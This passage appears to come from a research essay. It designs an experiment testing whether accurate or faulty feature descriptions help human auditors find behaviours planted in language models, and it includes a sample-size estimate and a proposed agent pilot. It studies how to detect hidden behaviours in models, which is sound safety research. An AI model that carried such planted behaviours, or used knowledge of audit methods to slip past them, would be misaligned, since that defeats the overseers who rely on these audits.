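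If hiding the descriptions also disabled the search box, the experiment couldn't separate how much descriptions help auditors find a dashboard from how much they help auditors understand it. In the main test, everyone should therefore receive the same list of active features in the same order. A second test could compare searching the descriptions with searching the activating texts.

Each auditor would investigate several models, never the same one twice, and each model would appear equally often in all three conditions. Some models should have no planted behaviour. The researchers would record whether the auditor found the behaviour, how long it took, and whether the auditor opened the activating texts before accepting a description.

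Suppose auditors succeed in 35% of audits without descriptions. If they succeed in 55% with accurate descriptions and 50% with faulty ones, the descriptions help and auditors are catching most of the errors. If success with faulty descriptions is instead 20%, auditors are relying on them without checking. If accurate descriptions leave the rate at 35%, the activating texts were enough, and descriptions are useful only for search.

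Nobody has done this, probably because it would take so much work. Detecting a rise from 35% to 55% with 80% power takes about 96 audits per condition, or 288 in total, treating the audits as independent. At half a day each, that is 144 days of skilled work. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their agent, so a pilot with agents would take much less work. It could expose flaws in the design, but only audits by people would show whether descriptions help them.
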